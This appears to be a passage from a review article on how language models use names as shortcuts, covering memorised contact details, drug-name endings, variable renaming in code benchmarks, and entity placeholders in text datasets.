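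In the first test, the prompt was the 100 tokens before the detail in the training text. The largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for those it did not. For phone numbers, the figures were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the successful phone number prompts already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number. With a threshold of 0.5, the success rate for email addresses was close to zero.

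The second test used prompts such as "The email of [name] is", sometimes with the person's phone number added. Across six versions of the prompt, the largest model produced 172 correct addresses, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign was usually very close to the person's name. Only three of the 172 were also among the successes in the first test.

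The best evidence that the models guess comes from people whose details were not in the training data. The researchers collected 16,826 such examples and removed any address the models had seen. The models succeeded about as often on these as on the training examples at each level of overlap. If most successes had come from memory, the models should have done clearly better on the training examples.

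Luo and colleagues also tried eight methods for detecting whether a passage had been in the training data, but these did little better than chance across 25 languages. The team repeated the extraction tests with GPT-J, an English model trained on a collection that includes emails from the energy company Enron. It reproduced 333 addresses, and these again had more overlap (0.77) than the ones it missed (0.55).

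When the researchers asked for lists of contact details without naming anyone, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. These were less than 0.3% of the email addresses and less than 0.3% of the phone numbers it generated, and many were public contacts such as "info@" addresses. But the prompts contained no name to guess from, and the study does not report how many of the details belonged to private individuals, so the results don't show that language models memorise almost no personal data.

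The overlap score can also miss a cue. A name in Cyrillic letters shares no characters with the same name in a Latin-letter email address, but a model may be able to convert one to the other. The largest model reproduced one Belarusian address with an overlap of zero, and it may have either memorized the address or guessed it by converting the name.

The models are small by current standards. The 13-billion-parameter model reproduced more addresses in the first test than the 1.3-billion-parameter one (527 versus 364), so the rates may not hold for much larger models.

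### Drug names as clues to what a drug does

Drugs allow a more direct test because many have both a generic name and a brand name, and swapping the two in a medical question doesn't change the correct answer. Gallifant and colleagues studied such swaps in 2024 and found that brand names can confuse models that mostly rely on generic or chemical names, according to *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

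A lower score after such a swap may mean that the model was using a shortcut, a clue in the generic name that the brand name lacks. The score could also drop without any shortcut if the training text contained less about the drug under its brand name.

Li and colleagues asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines, and the models often took the product names literally. One specialised model listed saiga horn as the only ingredient of Saiga Horn Capsules, which contain ten. The study didn't retest the models with changed names, so it can't show how much the names affected the scores. Some errors had another cause. One model listed licorice for 153 of the medicines, when only 55 contain it.

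Generic drug names follow a standard in which the ending often indicates the drug's class, so a name ending in "-cillin" suggests an antibiotic related to penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined real endings with invented beginnings to make fictitious drugs such as "dimicillin". They then asked ten models to choose a definition, with "non-existent drug" as one option. The real endings made the models more likely to choose the matching drug class, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

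To find out how much real drug names work in the same way, Mo and colleagues tested three smaller models on 653 drugs. For each drug, they compared the probability *p* of the correct definition under different names:

ending score = (*p*(invented beginning, real ending) − *p*(fully invented name)) / (*p*(real name) − *p*(fully invented name)).

If the model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.8 when only the ending is real and 0.1 for a fully invented name, the score is (0.8 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.875. Most of what the model appears to know about the drug then comes from the name's ending. The researchers calculated similar scores for the beginning of the name and for both parts together.

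Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending of the name for 206 drugs and on the full name for 157. Another 250 drugs showed no reliable difference between the real name and an invented one. The model answered multiple-choice questions correctly 92.8% of the time for drugs it identified by their endings and 93.2% for those it identified by their full names, so a multiple-choice test would not show whether it had learned facts about a particular drug or was guessing from the ending.

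The difference was larger when the researchers asked questions such as whether a drug was effective for a certain condition. The probabilities Qwen gave to "yes" and "no" indicated that it treated 90.4% of the drugs it knew by their full names as real, compared with 73.6% of those it identified by their endings. These figures don't measure whether its medical advice was correct.

The models' explanations did little to reveal their reliance on name endings either. Mo and colleagues took 70 real drugs that each model identified mainly by their endings and asked for an explanation with each answer. Qwen chose the correct definition 51 times but mentioned the ending in only three of those explanations.

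Inferring a drug's class from the ending of its name can be reasonable, since the World Health Organization standardised these endings for that purpose and a pharmacist would do the same. But the ending can mislead a model when a question is about one particular drug. OLMo-3-7B, another of the models, described the antihistamine antazoline using the mechanism of naphazoline, a different drug with the same ending.

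## Do code models follow the program or its names?

A question about a drug has to name the drug, but most names in a program are there for human readers. A computer runs `total = price * quantity` and `v1 = v2 * v3` in the same way, provided each new name replaces the old one everywhere. Researchers can therefore rename variables to check directly how much a model depends on names.

The result of a renaming test is the difference between two scores:

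drop = score on original items − score on renamed items.

The prompt, the model's settings and the marking all stay fixed. A positive drop means that the model did worse without the original names.

### Why the items need pairing

The test should compare each item with its own renamed copy. Let *b* be the number of items a model gets right before renaming and wrong afterwards, and *c* the number it gets wrong before and right afterwards. With *n* items,

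drop = (*b* − *c*) / *n*.

If a model loses 12 correct answers on a 100-item test after renaming and gains 10, its accuracy drops by only 2 points, even though the results changed for 22 items. A model that lost 2 correct answers and gained none would have the same drop but would depend much less on the names.

*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) shows that average scores can obscure how often renaming causes errors. The models wrote assertions, which check how a chip design behaves. Renaming lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score by 1.0 point and raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's by 9.8 points. But 10.2% of Qwen's correct results became wrong, as did 19.5% of DeepSeek's.

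The same study also added unnecessary parentheses to the designs without changing any names. This broke even more of the correct results, 21.8% for Qwen and 27.0% for DeepSeek. Some of the answers that change after renaming would probably change after any edit, so a renaming test is easier to interpret alongside a test that makes a harmless edit and keeps the names.

### One function, five sets of names

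*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of renaming code. The function below calculates an average price, and each of the other versions applies one of the four schemes to it.

```python
# Original
def average_price(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return total / len(prices)

# Numbered placeholders
def method1(var1):
    var2 = sum(var1)
    return var2 / len(var1)

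# Look-alike strings
def lIlIl(lIIlI):
    lIIll = sum(lIIlI)
    return lIIll / len(lIIlI)

# Terms from another field
def adrenaline_fd(glucagon_d6):
    cortisol_a2 = sum(glucagon_d6)
    return cortisol_a2 / len(glucagon_d6)

# Misleading names
def find_largest(words):
    longest = sum(words)
    return longest / len(words)
```

All five versions return 4.0 for the list [2, 4, 6]. The names `sum` and `len` stay because they belong to Python itself.

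Le and colleagues tested four models on two datasets. ClassEval contains Python classes (bundles of related functions) written to resemble everyday software. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-competition problems. The typical variable name is about eight characters long in ClassEval and about two in LiveCodeBench, where programmers often write `n` or `s`.

### Describing what code is for

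The first task was to summarise the code. GPT-4o marked each summary, and the researchers converted its marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | ClassEval classes, original | ClassEval classes, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
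| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Every model lost at least 11 points on ClassEval. On LiveCodeBench, where the original names carried little information, the changes ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7.

One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how a player wins. After renaming, it described the code line by line, as a series of updates to a grid, without mentioning a game.

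Some loss is reasonable here, because names convey part of a program's purpose. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored within half a point of each other before renaming and 18 points apart after it, on the same classes, so the renamed code must still have contained a good deal of information that GPT-4o didn't recover. GPT-4o also marked its own summaries and may have favoured them, although a constant bias would mostly cancel out when comparing its scores before and after renaming.

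### Predicting what code returns

In the second task, the model had to produce a program's output for a given input. A person could do this by following the code line by line, whatever the names were.

Le and colleagues kept only programs with many possible paths through the code, which left 37 ClassEval samples and 96 LiveCodeBench solutions. They ran each sample five times. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

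| Dataset and model | Original | Numbered placeholders | Look-alike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
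| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |

Renaming lowered the score in all but one of the 32 comparisons, but the size of the drop varied a lot. The paper's text says that nearly all models had double-digit drops on LiveCodeBench, but its table shows drops that large in 6 of the 16 comparisons, and DeepSeek V3 never lost more than 7.5 points.

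The samples are also small. One program is worth about 1 point on LiveCodeBench and 2.7 points on ClassEval. The standard error of a paired drop, which measures how far it might vary by chance, is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

GPT-4o's drop of 14.2 points with look-alike strings is about 14 of the 96 LiveCodeBench programs. If GPT-4o lost 14 correct answers and gained none, the standard error of the drop would be about 4 points. If it lost 24 and gained 10, the standard error would be about 6 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in either case. GPT-4o's drop of 0.6 points with misleading names is less than one program.

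### A check for memorised answers

Both datasets were public, so the programs and their outputs might have been in a model's training data. Familiar names could then help the model match a program to a memorised output without working through the code.

Le and colleagues tested this by changing the inputs:

1. They asked GPT-4o to write a new input for each program, with a different correct output from the one in the dataset.
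2. They removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily give the old output by chance.
3. They counted how often a model answered the new question with the old output.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output in 13 cases with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 9, 5 and 3 cases. DeepSeek V3 never did so on LiveCodeBench, but it gave the old output in 2 cases on ClassEval with the original names.

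These results suggest that names sometimes helped GPT-4o and Llama recall an answer. The counts are small, and they can't be converted to rates because the paper does not report how many programs remained after the second step.

Recall also can't explain most of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy with look-alike strings. Misleading names reduced the number of old outputs even more than look-alike strings did, from 13 to 2, yet GPT-4o's accuracy on the original inputs hardly changed. If GPT-4o had relied on recalled answers to score 82.9%, misleading names should have lowered its accuracy at least as much as look-alike strings did.

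### What can a drop prove?

A drop in performance after renaming shows that the change affected the model, but the drop could have several causes. The original names may have been a shortcut that let the model guess what the program did, or they may have helped it recall memorised code. Or the new names may be hard to read.

The last possibility is easy to overlook because a computer reliably distinguishes `lIIlI` from `lIIll`. A language model may split such strings into several unfamiliar tokens, and then has to track variables that differ by a single character to follow the program. A person would find this difficult too, even if they understood the code perfectly.

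GPT-4o's results on LiveCodeBench fit this explanation best. Misleading names remove the original names as completely as look-alike strings do, but they are ordinary words and easy to tell apart. GPT-4o scored 82.3% with misleading names and 68.7% with look-alike strings. Numbered placeholders fell in between at 75.5%, perhaps because `var1` and `var2` are also easier to mix up than two ordinary words. Llama 4 Maverick's scores followed the same order.

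On ClassEval, by contrast, misleading names lowered GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points and Qwen3-Coder's by 8.9, while look-alike strings lowered them by 1.9 and 5.3. Everyday software has longer names, which may be more likely to mislead a model when their meaning is wrong. But with only 37 samples, the difference between the two schemes amounts to one or two programs per model.

Separating the explanations requires further controls:

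| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost shortcut | Use names that suggest a particular wrong answer | The model's mistakes match the suggestion |
| Lost key to memorised code | Repeat the test on code written after the model's training ended | The drop disappears |
| Hard-to-read strings | Use unrelated but ordinary words that are easy to tell apart | The drop disappears |

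Another useful control would keep the look-alike strings but add a comment with the function's original name. If the score recovered, the missing information probably caused the drop, and if it stayed low, the strings themselves probably did.

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) offers some evidence that renaming can lower a model's score without removing the underlying skill. On the HumanEval-X benchmark, renaming cut the model's score from 76.49% to 40.20%. The researchers then adjusted how much weight the model gave to different parts of the input, and its score on the renamed code rose to 78.30%. On the CruxEval-X benchmark, renaming cut the score from 83.11% to 74.51%, and the adjustment raised it to 85.48%.

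### When wrong names suggest wrong answers

Renaming tests are older than these models. CodeXGLUE, a 2021 collection of code benchmarks, included a code-search test with renamed functions and variables. In code search, a model receives a description such as "convert a date to text" and must find the matching function among many. A function's name often repeats words from the description, so it is useful evidence in real searches too.

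Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, repeated this kind of test with more controls. They compared the original names with numbered placeholders and with names borrowed from an unrelated program. They measured code search by mean reciprocal rank, in which a search scores 1 if the correct function comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on.

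CodeBERT scored 93.05 out of 100 with the original names, 72.77 with placeholders and 37.06 with borrowed names. GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also receives information about how data moves through a program, scored 93.98, 79.81 and 45.82. The extra information seems to have reduced its dependence on names but not eliminated it.

A second experiment tested whether wrong names led models to a particular wrong answer. Each model saw a program and chose between two descriptions, the correct one and that of the program the borrowed names came from. With placeholders, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o mini all stayed within 0.4 points of their original accuracy of close to 99%. With borrowed names, they lost 20 to 26 points, and GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

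This result came from the models using the meaning of the new names, even where it conflicted with the program. The borrowed names were ordinary names from real code, so hard-to-read strings can't explain it. Nor can the loss of names the models needed to recall memorised code, because replacing the original names with placeholders barely reduced the performance of three of the models.

In one example, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the start of a function that calculated the average distance of some numbers from their mean. The model finished the function correctly with the original names and with placeholder names. When the function had the borrowed name `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code to count even and odd numbers instead, although the line above had calculated an average.

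Names mattered much less when the answer was plain from the nearby code. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the surrounding operations determined the type. Compared with the original names, renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The task was easy, though, and all the other names in the program stayed the same. The models could use the code when a few lines were enough, but following a long program is harder.

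It also helped a little when the researchers told the models that the names might have been changed and asked them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. Several summaries of code with borrowed names improved, but the models still did better on the original code.

### A comparison with students

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with 50 computer science students who had taken the same output-prediction test in an earlier study. The test used 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript.

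| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |

These were the two strongest models in the comparison, though both are small. Meaningless names barely lowered their scores, while misleading names lowered them by 11 to 12 points, the reverse of GPT-4o's pattern on LiveCodeBench. The meaningless names here were short and simple, so they may have been easier to follow than strings such as `lIIlI`.

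Most of DeepSeek's drop in accuracy with misleading names came from JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. In Python it fell from 70% to 65%. With only ten functions in each language, a few difficult items could account for much of the difference.

The students' average hardly changed, and the most experienced group did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original ones (40.5%). This group may have stopped trusting the names and read the code more carefully. Neither model showed the same improvement.

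### Do smaller drops make a better benchmark?

Le and colleagues turned their renamed programs into a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf. They report that most scores on it are within 3 to 7 points of those on the original ClassEval, and they take these small differences as a sign that ClassEval-Obf measures understanding more reliably.

If a model scores 80% on the original code and 77% after renaming, that suggests the original names did not inflate its score much. A large drop would be stronger evidence of inflation, but it could also happen because the model copes poorly with the odd new names.

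The four schemes in ClassEval-Obf measure different things. Placeholders test how well a model performs without helpful names, while misleading names test whether it can ignore false information. DeepSeek V3 lost 0.2 points when the names came from another field and 20.7 points when they were look-alike strings, so its average loss of about 6.7 points describes neither result well.

Renaming did not change the models' ranking either. Averaged over the four schemes, Qwen3-Coder still came first, followed by DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. The gap between first and last narrowed from 16.0 points to about 13.6.

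A better test of ClassEval-Obf would be to check whether its scores predict how models perform on new programs, which they can't have memorised, more accurately than ClassEval's scores do. The renamed programs are also public, so future models may learn them along with the originals.

### Strong models often cope without the names

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, tested models on code deliberately made hard to read, which companies sometimes do to protect their software. The models had to translate 164 short programs from C++, Go, Java or JavaScript into Python. The researchers ran the translations to see whether they worked.

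GPT-4.1 got 92.9% right with the ordinary code and 90.0% with the protected code. Qwen3-Coder-30B improved from 88.3% to 90.5%, although the paper's text says its score fell. Some weaker models lost more. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for example, fell from 71.8% to 59.6%, but DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B rose from 53.9% to 67.2%.

These figures combine five kinds of protection, only two of which are pure renaming. The study reports those two separately for Java, averaged over all seven models. Accuracy was 54.1% with the original code, 58.2% with numbered names and 56.6% with random ones. Removing the names therefore did not lower average accuracy, though the averages don't show how many individual programs had better or worse results.

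The test may not reveal much about how models use names, because its problems come from HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark that newer models may have memorised. The instructions also required a particular name for the finished Python function, so the prompt still contained one of the most helpful names. A small drop under these conditions doesn't show that a model would do equally well on an unfamiliar program.

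Wen and colleagues also asked each model to restore the protected code to a readable form before translating it. Six of the seven models did worse after this step, although new names should have helped if missing names were the main difficulty. GPT-4.1 fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. With restoration, it got right 69.8% of the programs that protection had caused it to get wrong, but it got wrong 8.4% of the much larger group it had got right both before and after protection.

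### When removing names improves the result

Names can also lead a model to identify an algorithm that the code doesn't implement. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance of Algorithm Recognition*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether pieces of real Java code implemented particular algorithms, such as binary search or bubble sort. They then replaced the identifiers with random names and repeated the test.

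Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real examples it finds. The table shows both, averaged over seven algorithms.

| Model | Precision, original | Precision, renamed | Recall, original | Recall, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 65% | 92% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

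Precision rose for every model. In the table, recall fell by 4 points for GPT-4o mini and 5 for Mixtral but rose by 4 for Llama, although according to the paper's text it fell for all three. The F1 score improved by 3 to 10 points.

Neumüller and colleagues suggest that the original names caused false alarms. A model could mistake a method called `sort` for bubble sort because of its name, even if the method uses another sorting algorithm. The dataset may contain more of these cases than ordinary software does, because its creators used text patterns to search for likely examples before people checked them. Such a search would tend to pick up code that contains the expected words but implements a different algorithm.

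The study also includes something close to a cue-only baseline. To save time, the researchers wrote simple filters that looked for telltale words. The filter for binary search required either "binary" or "search" and at least two other clues, such as `mid` or a pair like `low` and `high`. Across the seven algorithms, one set of these filters found 88% of the real examples, but only 28% of the matches it flagged were correct. Its F1 score was 0.40, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for the language models.

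So the words were highly informative but not enough on their own. In Juliet, by contrast, the function names matched the labels perfectly. The models' success after renaming shows they could often recognise an algorithm from its structure, and their higher precision shows they sometimes gave that structure too little weight when names were available.

### Tests on newer models

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and three models from 2026: Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. Each worked as a coding agent, a system that searches through a software project, edits files and runs commands. The agents had to fix 54 reported problems in real projects.

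The researchers made 20 altered copies of each project without changing how it behaved. They ran each agent once on every copy and 20 times on the original, to separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation between runs. They tested the four models in two agent programs on two benchmarks, for 16 combinations. The success rate fell in 13 of them, but by no more than 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in only 6.

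This test covered more than renaming. Each copy received 3 of 14 possible kinds of edit, chosen at random, so only about one in five would have included renaming. The renaming edit replaced variable names with synonyms, which kept most of their meaning. The results show that these agents were fairly robust to harmless changes in code, but give little evidence of how they would perform without informative names.

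The largest drop was for Claude Opus 4.5 in the simpler of the two agent programs, and three problems accounted for about two-thirds of it. An average over a few dozen tasks can depend heavily on a handful of them, even when each task is run 20 times.

Mahmud and colleagues also found problems that a test on a single function would miss. In one case, Claude searched a project for a word from the problem report and found unused text that the researchers had planted. In another, MiniMax checked the project's history, noticed the strange edits and undid them. A renaming test for agents would need to hide the project's history, or an agent might restore the original names.

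The way a model uses names can also depend on the task. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on two JavaScript programs. The model corrected misleading names in readable code, but when the code was heavily scrambled, it kept the wrong names in its cleaned-up version. Yet in 15 of 17 runs on one program, its comments described the misnamed operations correctly, so the wrong names didn't necessarily mean that it had misunderstood the code.

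Renaming doesn't remove every clue to the original names either. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could recover the original names in 51 Java projects after renaming. At best, they recovered 16.42% exactly, and some of their other guesses were close in meaning. In one example, a model inferred that a method renamed `g` had originally been `isReadable`. The method's code still contained a call to `canRead`, which kept its name because it belongs to Java's standard library. A model that does equally well before and after renaming may therefore be following the program, or it may be using the remaining names to infer the missing ones.

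## What is lost when names in documents are replaced by placeholders?

Names in documents are harder to replace than variable names in code, because they often carry information that appears nowhere else in the text. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, but if a placeholder hides the word "Paris", the reader may no longer know whether the sentence is about a city or a person.

### Deleting the names of regular posters

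The 20 Newsgroups collection contains about 18,000 messages posted to 20 online discussion groups in the early 1990s. Models trained on it are meant to learn to identify a message's topic from its content. But the messages also include headers, signatures and quotations from earlier messages, which often name the people involved.

*Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, trains a simple classifier on four of the groups. The five most influential words for the atheism group include "keith" and "caltech". Keith was a member who wrote from a Caltech address, and replies to him often quoted his name and address. These words wouldn't help the classifier recognize a discussion of atheism that didn't involve him.

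The library has three options for removing such text:

- `headers` deletes the block at the top of a message, which gives the sender, subject and technical details.
- `footers` deletes signatures.
- `quotes` deletes passages quoted from earlier messages.

Technical details can also be a cue. *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text* reports that many classifiers ranked "nntp", "posting" and "host" among the most informative words. All three come from a header line that was more common in some newsgroups than in others.

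With all three options on, the top words for atheism become "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post". "Don" is probably what remains of "don't" after the program splits words at the apostrophe, though it looks like another name.

scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* reports the effect on a classifier's score. Its F1 score fell to 0.773 when the developers stripped this text from the test messages only, which they describe as a large loss. It fell further when they stripped the training messages as well.

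Some of the lost information is legitimate, since the header includes the subject line and a quoted passage usually discusses the same topic as the reply. The developers also warn that the filters are far from perfect, and they leave them off by default. Two scores on this collection are therefore comparable only if both researchers used the same filter settings.

### A news article before and after

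Deleting names doesn't work for a reading test, because the questions have to refer to people in the text. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues used placeholders instead in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015). They collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, each published with bullet points summarising the story. To make a question, they removed one name from a bullet point, and the model had to find the missing name in the article. This produced about a million questions.

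A model could answer some questions without reading the article when the original words were left in place. For example, one Daily Mail headline became "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", and a program using only statistics on which words tend to occur together would answer "cancer".

Hermann and his team therefore processed each article in three steps:

1. They ran coreference software, which works out which words refer to the same person or thing.
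2. They replaced each person or thing with a numbered marker, using the same marker for every mention.
3. They shuffled the markers each time the model loaded the article.

The table shows parts of one example.

| | Original | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of article | The BBC producer allegedly struck by Jeremy Clarkson will not press charges … | the ent381 producer allegedly struck by ent212 will not press charges … |
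| Later in article | … he had subjected producer Oisin Tymon "to an unprovoked physical and verbal attack" | … he had subjected producer ent193 "to an unprovoked physical and verbal attack" |
| Question | Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson | producer X will not press charges against ent212 |
| Answer | Oisin Tymon | ent193 |

Someone who followed the news could answer the original question from memory, but a reader has to connect the two parts of the article to answer the second version.

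The shuffling matters because a permanent marker would be a new name. If Clarkson were `@entity212` in every article, a model could learn that `@entity212` presents a television programme. When the numbers change each time the model reads an article, a marker only shows which mentions in that article refer to the same entity. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes such markers as pointers with no meaning of their own.

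Shuffling the markers leaves other cues in place, including how often each entity is mentioned. The most frequently mentioned entity was the correct answer to 30.5% of the CNN questions and 25.6% of the Daily Mail ones.

How the markers are numbered can also affect accuracy. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, renumbered them in order of first appearance. Their model's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.6% on CNN and from 76.0% to 76.6% on Daily Mail, and training was faster. The new numbers didn't identify anyone, but a low number meant an early mention, which may have been a useful hint in a news story.

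Placeholders can also make learning easier. A rare name may appear too few times for a model to learn anything useful about it, while the same placeholders appear in every article. *Question Answering from Unstructured Text by Retrieval and Comprehension* (2017) gives this as the reason replacing names improved its system. A change in score after anonymisation can therefore reflect both easier training and lost information.

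### Questions that the processing spoiled

Chen and colleagues read 100 of the CNN questions. They judged 8 unanswerable because of coreference errors and another 17 ambiguous or very hard, even for people.

In one coreference error, a question asked which rapper had cancelled a show for `@entity280`, but the article said the show was for `@entity249`. The software had given the same organisation two markers, which removed the link between the question and the article.

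One of the hard questions was whose plane had crashed because of pilot error and snow. With the names replaced, the relevant sentence was mostly markers for the people on board, the aircraft and nearby places, and a reader couldn't tell which one belonged in the gap.

The model answered 70 of the 75 clearer questions correctly, but only 3 of the 8 with coreference errors and 1 of the 17 hard ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that models were already close to the highest score the dataset allowed. But they found 25 problem questions in a sample of only 100, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such questions runs from about 17% to 34%. They also didn't test the same questions with the names restored, so some of the 17 might have been hard even with names.

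### Why later work often kept the names

A reading test can limit guessing without hiding names. *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (2016) describes one such test, Who Did What, which keeps the real names and takes the passage and the question from separate articles about the same events.

Researchers also reused the CNN and Daily Mail articles to train summarisation systems, usually with the original names left in. Names are part of a summarisation system's output, and a summary saying that `@entity193` will not press charges against `@entity212` is no use to a reader. A system trained on placeholders would need another step to put the names back.

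Anonymisation has returned in finance, where researchers use language models to test predictions on old news. A model trained on later text may already know which companies got into trouble, a problem called look-ahead bias. Hiding company names should make that knowledge harder to use.

In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how well original and anonymised texts predicted when the rating agency S&P would downgrade a borrower's credit. The original texts gave significantly better predictions, and look-ahead bias did not explain the difference. Anonymisation had removed informative numbers and names, and their removal also changed how the models interpreted the remaining text. The researchers propose an "anonymization gap" that measures this loss without knowing what happened to the borrowers.

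The loss doesn't always change a study's conclusion. *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026) uses news to estimate how much the financial system could lose when a bank is in distress. Masking the names of eight banks and other identifying details changed the estimates slightly, but adding news still made them more negative during crises. A broad pattern like this can hold even if predictions about individual banks get worse.

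Masking may also fail to hide who a document is about. Anyone who remembers the Clarkson story can recognise it from the table's second column, and a language model may be able to as well. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing identifying details with similar ones from another text, so that the document no longer matches a real event. This keeps more of the text than summarising it would, but the new names have their own associations.

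Whether a name should stay depends on the task. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) studied text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. In their opening example, Alejandro feeds an injured bird in one story and eats it in another, while Jelani feeds the bird in a third. Of 19 models, 18 rated the two Alejandro stories more similar than the two about feeding the bird. The Alejandro stories also share more other words, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

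Manchanda and Shivaswamy made 20 copies of each film plot, changing only the names of people and countries. The average similarity between copies ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the model. A model unaffected by the names would score 1. They recommend removing names before comparing plots, but keeping them in, for example, an article about Albert Einstein.

### Typed and blank placeholders

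Relation extraction means identifying how two named things in a text are related, for example that one person is another's child. The task allows a direct comparison of placeholders because the names in a sentence can be replaced while the other words stay the same. A typed placeholder such as PERSON keeps the category of the hidden name, while a blank one keeps only its position.

*Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison on TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 examples with 42 possible labels, including "no relation". The table shows BERT's F1 scores, with a short example sentence for each format.

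| What the model saw | Illustration | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with names | Bill was born in Seattle | 68.3 |
| Sentence with typed placeholders | PERSON was born in CITY | 68.6 |
| Sentence with blank placeholders | SUBJECT was born in OBJECT | 57.0 |
| Names only | Bill, Seattle | 46.6 |
| Types only | PERSON, CITY | 27.7 |

A model given only the names scored 46.6, yet replacing the names with placeholders that gave their type did not lower BERT's score. Most of the useful information in the names was their type. From the type, a model can tell, for example, that a sentence says where Bill was born rather than in what year.

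Peng and colleagues examined a sample of the errors that BERT made with blank placeholders but not with names. In 42% of them, the sentence stated the relation clearly and the model still missed it, so BERT had probably been relying on the names to compensate for poor understanding of the text. In 31%, even a person could not have identified the relation without the names. The other 27% were ambiguous, for example because the placeholder could have stood for either a state or a country.

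Typed placeholders caused errors too. One sentence gave two versions of a boy's name, "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw". When PERSON replaced both, the model no longer identified them as alternative names for the same boy. But real names could also cause errors. "Washington" appeared in the training data only as a state where someone lived, and the model labelled it as the state of residence of a woman who was born there.

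Results with other models are less favourable to typed placeholders. In *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, Zhou and Chen (2021) found that the larger version of BERT scored 70.6 with typed placeholders and 72.9 with both the name and its type. For RoBERTa, a related model, the best scores were 60.9 with typed placeholders and 74.6 with both.

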